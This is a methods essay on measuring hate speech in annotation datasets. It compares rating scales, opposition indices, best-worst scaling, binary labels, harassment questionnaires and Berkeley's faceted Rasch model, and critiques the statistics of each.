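A better test would model how opinions turn into ratings. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing raw averages with such models. A cumulative link model assumes that each rater's opinion lies somewhere on a continuous line. It uses the data to estimate the thresholds that divide this line into the answer options, so the steps between options need not be equal. The model can also allow for raters who are generally stricter than others.

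Researchers could fit two versions of this model to hatefulness ratings, one in which opinions are equally spread for every post and one in which the spread can change with the post's position on the line. If the equal-spread version predicts the ratings just as well, including the high agreement at the ends, the scale is enough to explain that agreement. If the other version predicts new ratings clearly better, people probably do differ less about extreme posts. But when all the raters choose the lowest option, their ratings don't show how their opinions differ below the lowest threshold, so the answer there depends on the shape of the curve that the researchers assume.

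The ceiling alone cannot explain why raters agreed more on the least hateful comments than on the most hateful ones, because it is symmetrical, with the same value at 1.5 as at 4.5. Perhaps the least hateful comments had averages closer to their end of the scale. But the difference may also be real, since "not hateful at all" has a fairly clear meaning, whereas people can disagree about how bad a post has to be to deserve the top rating. The Estonian raters also agreed much more about very concrete words than about very abstract ones, so what people are rating seems to matter as well as the scale.

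### Two kinds of middling average

Disagreement can also put a post in the middle of the scale, since an even split between 1 and 5 averages 3. *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* raises this objection to concreteness ratings of 40,000 English words, with about 25 raters per word. A word's average rating does not necessarily show where it falls between abstract and concrete.

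The "moderately hateful" comments in a collection may therefore include both comments that most raters mildly disapprove of and comments on which raters sharply disagree. A careless rating can also move a comment towards the middle of the scale and make it look controversial. If four people rate a comment 1 and a fifth clicks on 5 by mistake, the average rises from 1 to 1.8 and the variance rises too.

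In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, five people judged each tweet, and those who called it hateful also rated its hatefulness from 1 to 5. Tweets that at least two raters called hateful had an average hatefulness of 2.48, compared with 3.56 for tweets that all five called hateful. The lowest average in the first group was 0.4, which is possible only if raters who saw no hate were counted as zeros. Part of the gap therefore comes from the scoring method, because each rater who saw no hate lowers the average.

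The researchers also labelled hateful tweets "early warning" if their average rating was at least 0.2 but below 3, and 72% fell into this group. A tweet with the ratings 5, 5, 4, 0 and 0 averages 2.8, so it would count as an early warning even though three of the five raters put it at or near the top of the scale. A tweet with five ratings between 2 and 3 would get the same label, although a moderator would probably want to treat the two differently.

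Zhang and Çöltekin developed an opposition index to find posts that divide raters into camps. It uses the shares of raters who chose low, middle and high ratings:

opposition index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The term min(P_low, P_high) is the share of raters in the smaller camp, so the index is 0 if either camp is empty. The last factor reduces the index if many raters chose the middle. On a scale from 0 to 2, the ratings 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2 give an index of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum. Six ratings of 1 have the same mean but give an index of 0.

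The first set of ratings comes from a real case, in which raters judged whether a tweet with an April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump and fake news was offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some raters took offence at the mockery of a politician, while others considered it ordinary political humour. Another tweet criticised men who use degrading words for their girlfriends, and quoted the words. Three raters gave it a 0 and two gave it a 2, perhaps because the two reacted to the quoted words and the other three to the criticism.

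Variance is enough to distinguish six 1s from an even split between 0 and 2. The opposition index adds information on longer scales, where ratings can be widely spread without splitting into opposing groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, Zhang and Çöltekin count 0 and 1 as low and 3 and 4 as high. The ratings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 2.5 and an opposition index of 0.64. The ratings 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a lower variance, 1.2, but a higher index, 0.8. However, the index treats a gap between 1 and 3 the same as one between 0 and 4.

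The index is also a rough measure when there are few raters. If four of five raters choose a low rating and one chooses a high one, the index is 0.4, so a single careless answer can produce that value. The index can never reach 1 with five raters, because they cannot split evenly. Zhang and Çöltekin chose their index because the standard tests for two peaks are unreliable with around five ratings per post, but any measure based on so few ratings is still very uncertain.

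### Predicting disagreement from the text

If software could predict disagreement from a post's text, researchers would know which posts need extra raters. Zhang and Çöltekin tested this on three collections. They used an existing language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then trained small networks on those numbers to predict either the ratings' variance or the soft label, which the researchers then used to calculate the variance.

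| Collection | Posts | Ratings per post | Scale | Correlation between predicted and actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | about 35,800 | about 4 | 0–2 | 0.34–0.39 |
| Hate speech | 5,990 | about 11 | 0–2 | 0.42–0.45 |
| Toxicity | about 106,000 | mostly 5 | 0–4 | 0.29–0.31 |

The correlations compare rankings, so a correlation of 1 would mean that the network put the posts in the right order from least to most disputed. The text contains some information about how much people will disagree, but the predictions are far from precise. The hate speech collection may have done best because it has the most ratings per post. With four or five ratings, the measured variance is a poor estimate of how divided people are, so even a perfect prediction would not match it closely.

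Some of the networks' success in predicting disagreement may come from the link between a post's average rating and how much raters disagree about it. Zhang and Çöltekin included a simple baseline that learned only what share of raters would choose an answer above the midpoint. On hate speech it reached a correlation of 0.435, within the range of the more elaborate networks. A network that can estimate roughly how hateful a post is can also predict that raters will agree about a harmless one. Testing the networks on posts with the same average rating would show how well they predict disagreement without this shortcut.

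The networks also predicted whether a post's toxicity ratings would differ at all, with an F1 score of about 0.92. This score combines the share of predicted disagreements that are real with the share of real disagreements found. A program that always predicted disagreement would score about the same, because raters disagreed at least slightly on around 85% of the posts.

Posts with strongly opposed ratings were the hardest to predict. When the actual opposition index was close to 1, the networks predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin offer several explanations. Such posts are rare, so the networks had few examples to learn from. A few stray ratings can also inflate the index. The split may be due to the raters' politics, experiences or understanding of the guidelines rather than the text itself. The networks also had no information about the raters' backgrounds, which varied from post to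 post.

Stray ratings could have a large effect. Suppose that 80% of the public would give a post the lowest rating and 20% the highest. The opposition index for the whole public is then 0.4. But five randomly chosen raters will split three to two about a quarter of the time, which gives an index of 0.8. A network that predicts 0.4 will then appear to underestimate the opposition, even though its prediction is correct for the whole public. This probably explains some of the networks' failure on the most opposed posts.

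### How many raters a post needs

*Online hate ratings vary by extremes* concludes that comments at the ends of the scale probably need fewer ratings for stable results. Zhang and Çöltekin likewise suggest moving raters from posts people agree on to posts likely to divide them. This advice holds for estimating an average even if the scale produces much of the agreement, because low variance, whatever its cause, makes an average precise.

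Suppose a research team wants the average rating to have a standard error (its typical chance error) of no more than a quarter of a step. The number of raters needed is the variance divided by 0.25², rounded up. That is seven raters for the imaginary post B, which has a variance of 0.40, and 17 for post A, which has a variance of 1.02. If the public is evenly split between the two ends of a five-point scale, the variance is 4 and the team needs 64 raters.

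In that last case, a precise average would be of little use because it would describe a view that nobody holds. The team would learn more from the soft label, and noticing the split takes fewer raters than estimating the average precisely. With five raters from an evenly split public, the opposition index will be 0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time, so the split will often look like one person's odd answer. With 11 raters, the index will be that low only about 6.5% of the time.

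The team does not know in advance which posts will divide people, and predictions from the text are weakest for the posts that divide raters most. It could instead start with five raters per post and add more wherever their ratings differ widely. This would save a lot of work on clear cases but would miss some minority views. If 20% of the public strongly disagrees with the rest about a post, the first five raters will all be on the same side about a third of the time, and the team will not add more.

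Experiments that compare average ratings under two instruments can also have more trouble detecting a difference near the centre of the scale. Fünderich and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a difference of half a step on a seven-point scale with 192 participants in two equal groups, assuming that answers are as spread out as the scale allows. The chance is about 80% if the averages lie at the end of the scale, but less than 25% at its centre. An experiment on moderately hateful posts may therefore need many more participants than one on extreme posts to find an effect of the same size.

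## Binary labels, rating scales and rankings compared on the same posts

The German survey changed both the topic and the format of its questions, so it could not show the effect of format alone. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, compared a binary question, a rating scale and best-worst scaling on the same 4,000 Italian tweets. They selected the tweets using keywords related to immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and asked raters to consider only these groups as targets. At least three crowd workers judged each tweet in each format.

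For the binary question, a tweet counted as hate speech if it incited, promoted or justified hatred, violence or intolerance towards one of the groups, or if it demeaned, dehumanised or threatened that group. Under the guidelines, slurs, slander and blasphemy were not enough by themselves.

The rating scale had five options:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +1 | positive |
| 0 | neutral, ambiguous or unclear |
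| −1 | negative, but polite and open to dialogue |
| −2 | negative and insulting or aggressive |
| −3 | strongly negative, with open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination |

The researchers kept familiar terms such as "hateful language" out of these descriptions because they expected people to apply them by intuition. For best-worst scaling, workers saw sets of four tweets, and each tweet appeared in four sets, with different other tweets each time.

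In the researchers' own model answers, a call for the death penalty for all Muslims in Europe gets a "yes" on the binary question and a −3 on the scale. A complaint that migrants always get a seat and never pay gets a "no" and a −1. The complaint therefore has the same binary label as a neutral news item but a different rating on the scale.

### How much of the collection was hateful

By majority vote, about 16% of the tweets were hate speech under the binary question. The other two instruments produce a number for each tweet, so the share of hateful tweets depends on where the researchers put the cut-off. They averaged the ratings and tried three cut-offs. About 25% of the tweets had an average below −0.5, 10% were below −1 and under 4% were below −1.5. Best-worst scores run from −1 to 1, and the share of tweets above the cut-off fell from 45% at 0 to 4% at 0.75. (These two shares come from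 the table of classifier results. The text of the paper gives 41% for the cut-off at 0.)

Poletto and colleagues suspect that workers overuse "yes" when they have no milder option. They may be right, but the results don't establish it. The binary definition includes demeaning a group, so it probably covers many tweets that deserve a −2 as well as those that deserve a −3. Averaging also moves tweets away from the end of the scale. If two workers rate a tweet −3 and a third rates it 0, the average is −2, while a majority vote would ignore the third worker. To test for overuse, researchers could ask the same people both questions about the same tweets and see how often they say "yes" to a tweet they rate −1.

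The researchers also sorted the average ratings into bands. About 27% of tweets were neutral or positive, half were negative but polite, 20% were insulting and less than 3% were open incitement. These shares are hard to reconcile with the cut-offs. If each band held the averages closest to its label, about 73% of tweets would be below −0.5, not 25%. The "polite" band probably includes many tweets with averages just below 0, so its size doesn't show that half of the tweets expressed a clearly negative view.

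Another problem with the scale is that a worker who can't tell whether a tweet is sarcastic has to choose 0, the same rating as for a neutral tweet. If the other two workers read it as incitement and choose −3, the 0 makes the tweet look milder, although the doubtful worker never judged it to be mild. A separate "can't tell" option would avoid this.

Negative numbers on a scale may also affect ratings. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) summarise survey experiments in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, even though the verbal labels at the ends were the same. People seem to have understood a negative number as the presence of an opposite quality and 0 as only an absence. In another experiment, numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.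 The Italian scale used negative numbers for hostile tweets, so it may have discouraged workers from choosing those numbers. Poletto and colleagues did not try the same descriptions with the numbers 0 to 4.

### Agreement, time and cost

Workers agreed fully on about 70% of the tweets with the binary question, 25% with the rating scale and 40% with best-worst scaling. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable. The formats differ in how often workers would agree by chance. Three workers who ignored the tweets and each said "yes" at random 16% of the time would still all agree on 60% of them. Three workers choosing at random among five equally likely ratings would all agree only 4% of the time, and three picking the most hateful of four tweets at random would all agree 6% of the time.

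Agreement on the binary question was rather low. If exactly three workers judged every tweet, full agreement on 70% of tweets and a hateful majority on 16% imply an alpha between about 0.23 and 0.48, depending on how the split votes fell. Even 0.48 is well below the lower of Krippendorff's two thresholds.

Rater pay was almost the same for the binary question and the rating scale, but the scale took about twice as long to complete. Best-worst scaling took the longest and cost the most.

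*The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) compared how long the two methods take in a related task. Four linguists looked for bias in employees' messages praising colleagues, such as a compliment to an engineer that adds "for a woman". Sorting a sentence into categories took 25 seconds on average, and judging a set of four sentences took 60 seconds. For 107 sentences, each linguist spent about 45 minutes on categories and three and a half hours on best-worst scaling, or roughly 4.5 times as long. The three and a half hours correspond to about two sets per sentence. With one set per sentence, best-worst scaling would have taken about 2.4 times as long as the categories.

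### What a best-worst score means

The usual way to calculate a best-worst score is

score = (times chosen as most hateful − times chosen as least hateful) ÷ number of judgements

In the Italian experiment, a tweet that appeared in four sets, each judged by three workers, received 12 judgements. If workers chose it as the most hateful six times and the least hateful once, its score is (6 − 1) ÷ 12, or 0.42.

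This score ranks the tweet against the others but does not show whether it is hate speech. Every judgement adds a point to one tweet and takes a point from another, so if all tweets appear equally often, their average score is always 0, however hateful they are. Given 4,000 recipes, raters would still have to name the most hateful one in each set, and a recipe containing a rude joke might well score close to 1.

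The score at which hate speech begins therefore depends on prevalence. Suppose that raters never make mistakes and that a tweet is more hateful than a share q of the collection. It will be the most hateful in a random set if all three companions are less hateful, which has a probability of q³. It will be the least hateful with a probability of (1 − q)³. Its expected score is therefore

q³ − (1 − q)³

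If 16% of the tweets are hate speech, the mildest of these has a q of 0.84 and an expected score of 0.59. If half are hate speech, the mildest has an expected score of 0. Someone who applies one collection's cut-off to another may therefore change the definition of hate speech without noticing.

A tweet's score also depends on chance, because the other tweets in its sets may be mild or extreme. With four sets per tweet, the score of the tweet at 0.59 would typically be off by about 0.25 in either direction, even with perfect raters. Adding raters to the same sets does not reduce this error, but adding new sets does. With eight sets per tweet, the error is about 0.18.

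Glenn and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling makes judgements lean slightly towards finding bias, and they see a similar tendency in the Italian results. In their own data, 33% of the sentences had the lowest value when raters used categories, compared with 11% under best-worst scaling. But only one sentence in each set of four can be chosen as the least biased, so if all sentences appear equally often, no more than a quarter can have the lowest score, −1. Any disagreement between raters lowers this share further. The difference may therefore come entirely from the scoring method.

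Best-worst scaling also wastes raters' time when hate speech is rare, because many of the sets they compare contain only harmless posts. At a prevalence of 3%, 89% of random sets contain no hate speech, and at 16%, half contain none. Glenn and colleagues avoided much of this waste by first removing sentences in which the linguists had found little or no bias, but the choice of sentences to rank then depended on a different measure of bias.

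Finally, scores from two collections are not comparable, because each score depends on the other posts in its collection. Glenn and colleagues point out that adding texts later means running a new task on the old and new texts together. Mixing a few of the old posts into the new sets as reference points might be enough. To find out where hate speech begins, researchers could also ask raters the binary question about posts at regular intervals along the ranking. Raters would disagree about some of these posts, but researchers would know what a given score corresponds to.

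### Training a classifier on each set of labels

Poletto and colleagues reasoned that software should learn better from better labels. They converted the ratings and the best-worst scores to "yes" or "no" at several cut-offs, then trained the same simple classifier on the labels from each instrument. In each of ten rounds, the classifier learned from nine tenths of the tweets and labelled the remaining tenth.

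The F1 score for hateful tweets measures how well the classifier identifies them. The macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for tweets that are not hateful. The table also gives the F1 score a program would get by labelling every tweet hateful, which is 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the share of hateful tweets.

| Labels | Hateful tweets | F1, hateful: classifier | F1, hateful: always "yes" | Macro F1 |
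|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary question | 15.9% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.627 |
| Rating below −0.5 | 25.4% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.585 |
| Rating below −1 | 10.3% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.594 |
| Rating below −1.5 | 3.6% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.512 |
| Best-worst above 0 | 44.7% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.644 |
| Best-worst above 0.25 | 25.6% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.635 |
| Best-worst above 0.5 | 12.7% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.601 |
| Best-worst above 0.75 | 3.8% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.518 |

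The researchers conclude that best-worst scaling with a low cut-off produces the best training material, citing in particular its higher F1 for hateful tweets. However, this score tends to rise with the share of hateful tweets, whatever the quality of the labels. At the cut-off of 0, the classifier scores 0.60, slightly worse than the 0.62 that calling every tweet hateful would score. With the binary labels, it scores 0.35, clearly better than the 0.27 for calling every tweet hateful.

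Macro F1 is a fairer comparison. A program that labels every tweet hateful does badly on it, and one that guesses at random in the right proportions gets about 0.5 whatever the share of hateful tweets. Best-worst scaling leads the binary question by only 0.017 on this measure, and the lead disappears if the shares of hateful tweets are similar. The binary labels, with 16% hateful, fall between the best-worst labels with 13% and those with 26%. Interpolating linearly between those two results gives a macro F1 of about 0.61 at 16%, slightly below the 0.627 for the binary question.

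The rating scale does worse than best-worst scaling even when both label about the same share of tweets as hateful. At a share of about 25%, the macro F1 is 0.585 for the ratings and 0.635 for best-worst scaling. Averages of three ratings may be too noisy. The cut-off of −0.5 also separates neutral tweets from politely negative ones, which may use much the same words.

The larger problem is that the researchers tested each classifier only against labels collected with the same instrument as its training labels. The results therefore measure how easily the classifier could learn the labels, not whether the labels were right. If raters had labelled tweets as hateful whenever they contained the word "terrorist", the classifier would have scored almost perfectly. A better test would be to train a classifier on each set of labels and score every classifier on the same new tweets, labelled by experts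 using a detailed rulebook.

### The known faults of rating scales

People argue for ranking posts largely because of older complaints about rating scales. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) list four in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Two raters who feel the same about an item may score it differently. One rater may score the same item differently on different days. Many raters favor one part of the scale, often the middle. Finally, the steps are fixed, so a rater cannot place an item between two options, and adding many more options may overwhelm people.

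Raters can differ widely in how they use a scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ways of collecting experts' aesthetic judgements. The experts' average ratings on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert chose 1 or 5 for only 10% of items, while another did so for 81%, using the scale almost as a binary question. When the experts compared two items at a time instead, their rankings matched the group's somewhat better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the ratings.

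Raters in crowd work usually see different posts, so a post may have a high average because it is hateful or because its raters tend to give high scores. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of four posts is the most hateful.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested both methods by measuring how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. For the rating scale, 20 crowd workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, the researchers made twice as many sets as terms and had ten workers judge each set, which gave the same total number of answers. They then randomly split the answers to each question in half, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. This correlation, the split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale.

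Best-worst scaling had a greater advantage when there were fewer answers. It reached a reliability of 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, while the rating scale needed ten. It also did much better on difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", its reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for the rating scale. There were only 83 of these phrases, and because all are positive, small errors can easily change their order.

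The workers also rated 180 terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. They changed their rating in 37% of cases, and more often after a longer interval. When they changed a rating, they moved it by an average of 1.27 steps. There was no such test for best-worst scaling, so the 37% is evidence against rating scales but doesn't show that people are more consistent when they compare.

Equal numbers of answers do not mean equal amounts of work, because a best-worst answer requires reading four items and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open how the workloads compare. By Glenn and colleagues' timings, three best-worst answers take 180 seconds and ten single judgements take 250, so best-worst scaling would save about 28% of the time while using 70% fewer answers. The saving could be even smaller for tweets, which take longer to read than single words.

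The reliability of 0.98 also does not account for some error, because both halves used the same sets. A word that happened to have mild companions had them in both halves, so the resulting error was the same in each and did not lower the correlation. By the calculation above, scores from perfect raters judging two entirely new collections of sets, with eight sets per word, would correlate at only about 0.90. Average ratings contain no error from companions, so the comparison favours best-worst scaling. For the same reason, it cannot support another of the paper's conclusions, that the number of different sets hardly matters if the number of answers is the same.

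Best-worst scaling has been less reliable with social media comments than with words. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used it to score the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight sets and six workers judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. The split-half reliability of the rankings was 0.86, with six answers per comment in each half. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had needed only half as many for 0.95. People probably agree less about offensiveness than about whether a word is positive.

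Hada and colleagues did not report an agreement measure such as alpha because, they explain, useful disagreement would lower it. If two comments in a set are about equally offensive, some raters will pick one and some the other, and this split gives the comments similar scores. The researchers also expect comparisons to reduce the effect of desensitisation. Someone who has just read a series of very offensive comments may no longer find a moderate one offensive, but can still tell which of two comments is worse. This seems plausible, but they did not test it.

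Research elsewhere in the social sciences gives some support for having people compare texts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which scores based on people's choices between pairs of texts were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. It also notes that studies of either method often lack an adequate comparison with the other. The Italian experiment is one of the few to compare the methods directly on hate speech, and it did not measure the reliability of its scores.

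### Categories with ratings added

*Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* asked raters to choose a category for each tweet before rating its strength, and counted raters who saw no hate as zeros. Five native Amharic speakers labelled each of about 8,300 tweets as hate, offensive, normal or indeterminate. Fleiss' kappa for the categories was 0.49, and all five chose the same category for 39% of the tweets. The paper gives no separate figure for agreement on strength, so it is unclear how much the ratings add to the categories.

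They take the wide range of average ratings, from 0.4 to 5 for hateful tweets, as evidence that hatefulness is a continuum. It may well be one, but these averages do not establish it, because averages can vary widely even if every rater thinks in terms of yes and no. If five raters each gave a 5 to every tweet they considered hateful and a 0 to all others, tweets that two to five of them considered hateful would average 2, 3, 4 or 5.

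The researchers then joined the two scales into one, with 0 for normal tweets, 1 to 5 for offensive ones and 6 to 10 for hateful ones. The mildest hateful tweet now scores higher than the most offensive tweet that attacks no group, so a polite generalisation about an ethnic group would outrank a string of personal insults. That ranking makes sense if the scale is meant to measure hatefulness, but then there is no reason for a very offensive tweet to score higher than a normal one.

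Their best language models predicted positions on the combined scale with a correlation of 0.80, but a model that recognised only the three categories would also get a high correlation.

The researchers' names for the upper part of the hatefulness scale should also be read with caution. They labelled tweets with an average rating of 4 or more "violence and incitement", which applied to 11% of the tweets that at least two raters had called hateful. But raters had only chosen a number between "less hate" and "very hate" and were not asked whether the tweet called for violence.

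### Sliders and free numbers

A slider would remove the fixed steps of a rating scale, and magnitude estimation would also remove its upper limit. No published study appears to have directly tested either for rating how hateful a post is. *How do you feel?* (2023) used magnitude estimation, but to measure how strongly people agree or disagree with a platform's moderation decisions.

Research on other subjects gives little reason to expect a large improvement from sliders. According to Jo and colleagues, continuous scales preserve more information than stepped ones, but neither kind has consistently been more reliable or valid. Some studies report better consistency with more response options, while others report that very fine scales make answers less reliable. Sliders also don't correct for raters' preferences for different parts of the range.

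A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign raters to use a slider, a five-point scale, magnitude estimation or best-worst scaling, with the same posts and definition of hate speech for everyone. They could then compare how closely the scores from two separate groups match for each instrument, allowing each instrument the same amount of raters' time rather than the same number of answers.

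### A questionnaire for single tweets

With all of these instruments, raters make one overall judgement. *Modifying Existing Aggression and Verbal Violence Scales for Measuring Harassment*, an early attempt by Guberman and Hemphill to measure verbal violence in tweets, used 14 narrower items instead. Most of them were adapted from the Buss–Perry Aggression Questionnaire, a psychological test in which people describe their own behaviour. Raters marked each item as characteristic of the tweet, uncharacteristic or not sure, and the tweet's score was the number of items marked characteristic. The tweets came from GamerGate, a dispute about video games that had become known for online harassment.

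Crowd workers had to pass training by matching the researchers' answers on at least 12 of the 14 items for a tweet. Even so, when two workers judged each of 20 practice tweets, they agreed on only 70% of the answers on average. Agreement ranged from 94% on threats of violence to 31% on whether the writer was defending their own or their group's image. Two people choosing at random among three options would agree 33% of the time.

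The 94% is not encouraging either, because the tweets contained almost no threats and workers mostly agreed on their absence. One item covered threats made to protect the writer's rights and another covered all other threats, so no single threat should have counted as both. Workers could not apply this distinction when they did see a threat. They later rated 900 tweets and marked only two as threats, and they marked each of those two as both kinds.

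Guberman and Hemphill found several other reasons for disagreement in the workers' comments. Workers mentioned dead links or missing content 107 times and a lack of context 42 times. Only some knew the controversy well enough to recognise a reply to an accusation. Workers also disagreed about whether someone who shares a link to a hostile article is endorsing it, and whether a tweet addressed to an ally is also aimed at opponents who can read it.

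Some of the trouble came from the questionnaire. A statement such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me" describes a habit, which is hard to judge from a single tweet. Guberman and Hemphill had to change this one into an item about sharing opinions of people or groups the writer disagrees with, which a civil tweet can also do. They recommend starting from the kinds of harassment that occur in tweets. An item they had written this way, about attacks on someone's credibility, suited the tweets better than many of the adapted items, although workers agreed on it only 63% of the time.

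Another weakness of the total score is that every item counts the same. A polite tweet that disagrees with a critic, complains of unfair treatment and defends the writer's group gets three points, while a bare threat of violence may get only one. To place tweets on a meaningful scale, researchers also need to know how extreme a tweet has to be before raters mark each item. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* set out to estimate this.

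## Building a hatefulness scale from many questions

The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, asked thousands of people ten questions about each comment and combined their answers into one score. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which estimates how hateful each comment is together with two kinds of threshold: how hateful a comment must be before people answer "yes" to a given question, and how hateful it must be before a given rater answers "yes".

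### Eight levels and ten questions

The researchers began with a theoretical scale of eight levels: counterspeech (which argues against hate), supportive speech, neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They put calls for genocide at the top and treated the milder forms of hate speech as steps towards it. In Rwanda, for example, radio broadcasts called Tutsi people cockroaches before the mass killings.

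The researchers then read thousands of comments to find good examples of each level, and refined the levels when an example was hard to place. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, describe the resulting reference set as 70 comments, ten for each of seven levels. By then the researchers had dropped the bias level and replaced counterspeech with supportive speech as the level furthest from hate.

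The first question asked how negative or positive the comment was. Raters then said whether it was directed at or about anyone because of race, religion, gender or another listed characteristic. If not, the survey skipped the questions about the group. Otherwise, raters judged how respectful the comment was towards the group, whether it attacked or defended the group, and whether it presented the group as inferior or superior. They also said how far they agreed that the comment insulted, humiliated or dehumanised the group, called for violence against it, or called for the mass killing of its members. Including the first, these nine questions had five answer options each. The tenth asked directly whether the comment was hate speech, with the options "yes", "no" and "unclear".

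The screen underlined known slurs, and raters who moved the mouse over one saw which group it might insult. This should have reduced disagreement caused by unfamiliar words, but it may also have made raters more suspicious of comments that used a slur harmlessly. The definition in the tenth question also encouraged this suspicion, because it counted slurs and derogatory language towards anyone as hate speech, even if the target did not belong to the group that the slur refers to.

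### Linking the raters

The 50,070 comments came from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in 2019. A random sample would have contained very little hate speech, so Kennedy and colleagues trained two programs on 4,000 comments from a pilot study, one to estimate whether a comment mentions a group and the other to estimate how hateful it is. The researchers then picked many comments that seemed supportive or very hateful and few that seemed neutral or irrelevant.

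The raters were 11,143 workers in the United States, recruited through the crowd work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each was paid $7 to judge 26 comments, 20 of them new and six from the reference set. Each new comment was meant to go to four raters.

The overlap is essential for comparing raters. Suppose one rater calls 15 of 20 comments insulting and another calls only five of 20 insulting. If they had no comments in common, the first may have a lower threshold or may have received nastier comments. Their answers to reference comments that they both judged help to separate these two explanations. Two raters who share no comments can still be compared through a third who shares some with each. The researchers checked that all the raters and comments formed one connected network, in which no two points were more than six links apart.

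### The many-facet Rasch model

The model describes how likely a rater is to choose one answer option over the option just below it:

log(p_k ÷ p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here p_k is the probability that the rater chooses option k, and p_(k−1) is the probability that they choose the next one down. The researchers numbered the options so that a higher number always means a more hateful comment. The logarithm is the natural one, and the other terms are as follows:

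- θ (theta) is the comment's hatefulness score.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question. A comment has to be more hateful before raters say that it calls for genocide than before they say that it is disrespectful, so the genocide question has a higher difficulty.
- α (alpha) is the rater's severity. It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of choosing option k instead of the option below it. It can differ from question to question.

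In this model, a rater with higher "severity" has a higher threshold and calls fewer comments hateful. The name is easy to misread because a severe judge usually condemns more people.

For a yes/no question, the probability of a "yes" is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ − α − τ))

Suppose a comment has a θ of 1, and both δ and τ are 0. For a rater with a severity of −1, the exponent is −2 and the probability of a "yes" is 0.88. For one with a severity of +1, the exponent is 0 and the probability is 0.50. The two raters will give different answers half the time, since 0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.50.

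The two raters would disagree half the time, as often as two people tossing coins, yet their answers fit the same score for the comment. The first rater's log-odds of a "yes" are 2, and adding that rater's severity of −1 gives a score of 1. The second rater's log-odds are 0, and adding a severity of +1 also gives 1.

Researchers see only the answers, not the probabilities. Their software searches for the scores, difficulties, severities and option thresholds that best account for all the answers together. A rater's estimated severity therefore draws on all their answers about their 26 comments.

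The model makes the strong assumption that the ratio between two raters' odds of saying "yes" is the same for every comment and every question. In the example, the first rater's odds are always e², or about 7.4, times the second rater's.

### Consistency instead of agreement

Agreement between raters in the Berkeley data is poor by the usual standards. Sachdeva and colleagues found Krippendorff's alphas below 0.5 for all ten questions, with the hate speech question highest. But Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters with different severities should give different answers. They want each rater to be consistent, so that a single severity summarizes that person's ratings well.

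Agreement also depends on which comments are rated. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) computed alpha for the human ratings of the 70 reference comments and found values from 0.54 for inferior or superior status to 0.81 for respect. The researchers had chosen these comments as clear examples, which probably explains much of the improvement. Some of it may come from the type of alpha, since Sachdeva and Boudol used the ordinal version and the earlier paper does not specify which version it used.

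The project measured each rater's consistency with a statistic called infit. It divides the squared gaps between a rater's answers and the model's predictions by the squared gaps that chance alone should produce. The result should be close to 1 if a rater's answers fit the model. Someone who clicks at random gets a higher value, and someone whose answers vary too little, perhaps because they favour certain options, gets a lower one. The researchers removed raters with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37.

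They also removed raters who reported a target group in fewer than 20% of their comments. All raters had received at least six comments with a target, or 23% of the 26, and the researchers expected about 71%. Many raters had reported a target in only one comment, possibly because answering "none of the above" made the survey shorter.

These two rules removed 24% of the raters and left 8,472. After further checks for speed, location and extreme severity, Kennedy and colleagues kept 7,619. According to UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, the public version has 7,912 raters, 39,565 comments and 135,556 ratings, each by one person of one comment. The average is 3.4 raters per comment, but the reference comments have hundreds each. If the data include every remaining rater's ratings of six reference comments, the other comments average only about 2.2 raters each instead of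 the planned four.

Screening for consistency is fairer than screening for agreement, because it doesn't penalise raters for having a high or low threshold. But infit measures consistency by comparing each rater with the order of comments and questions that best fits the whole group. A rater who considers polite stereotypes much worse than crude insults may apply that view consistently and still look erratic. Removing raters with extreme severities is also odd in a project designed to adjust for severity.

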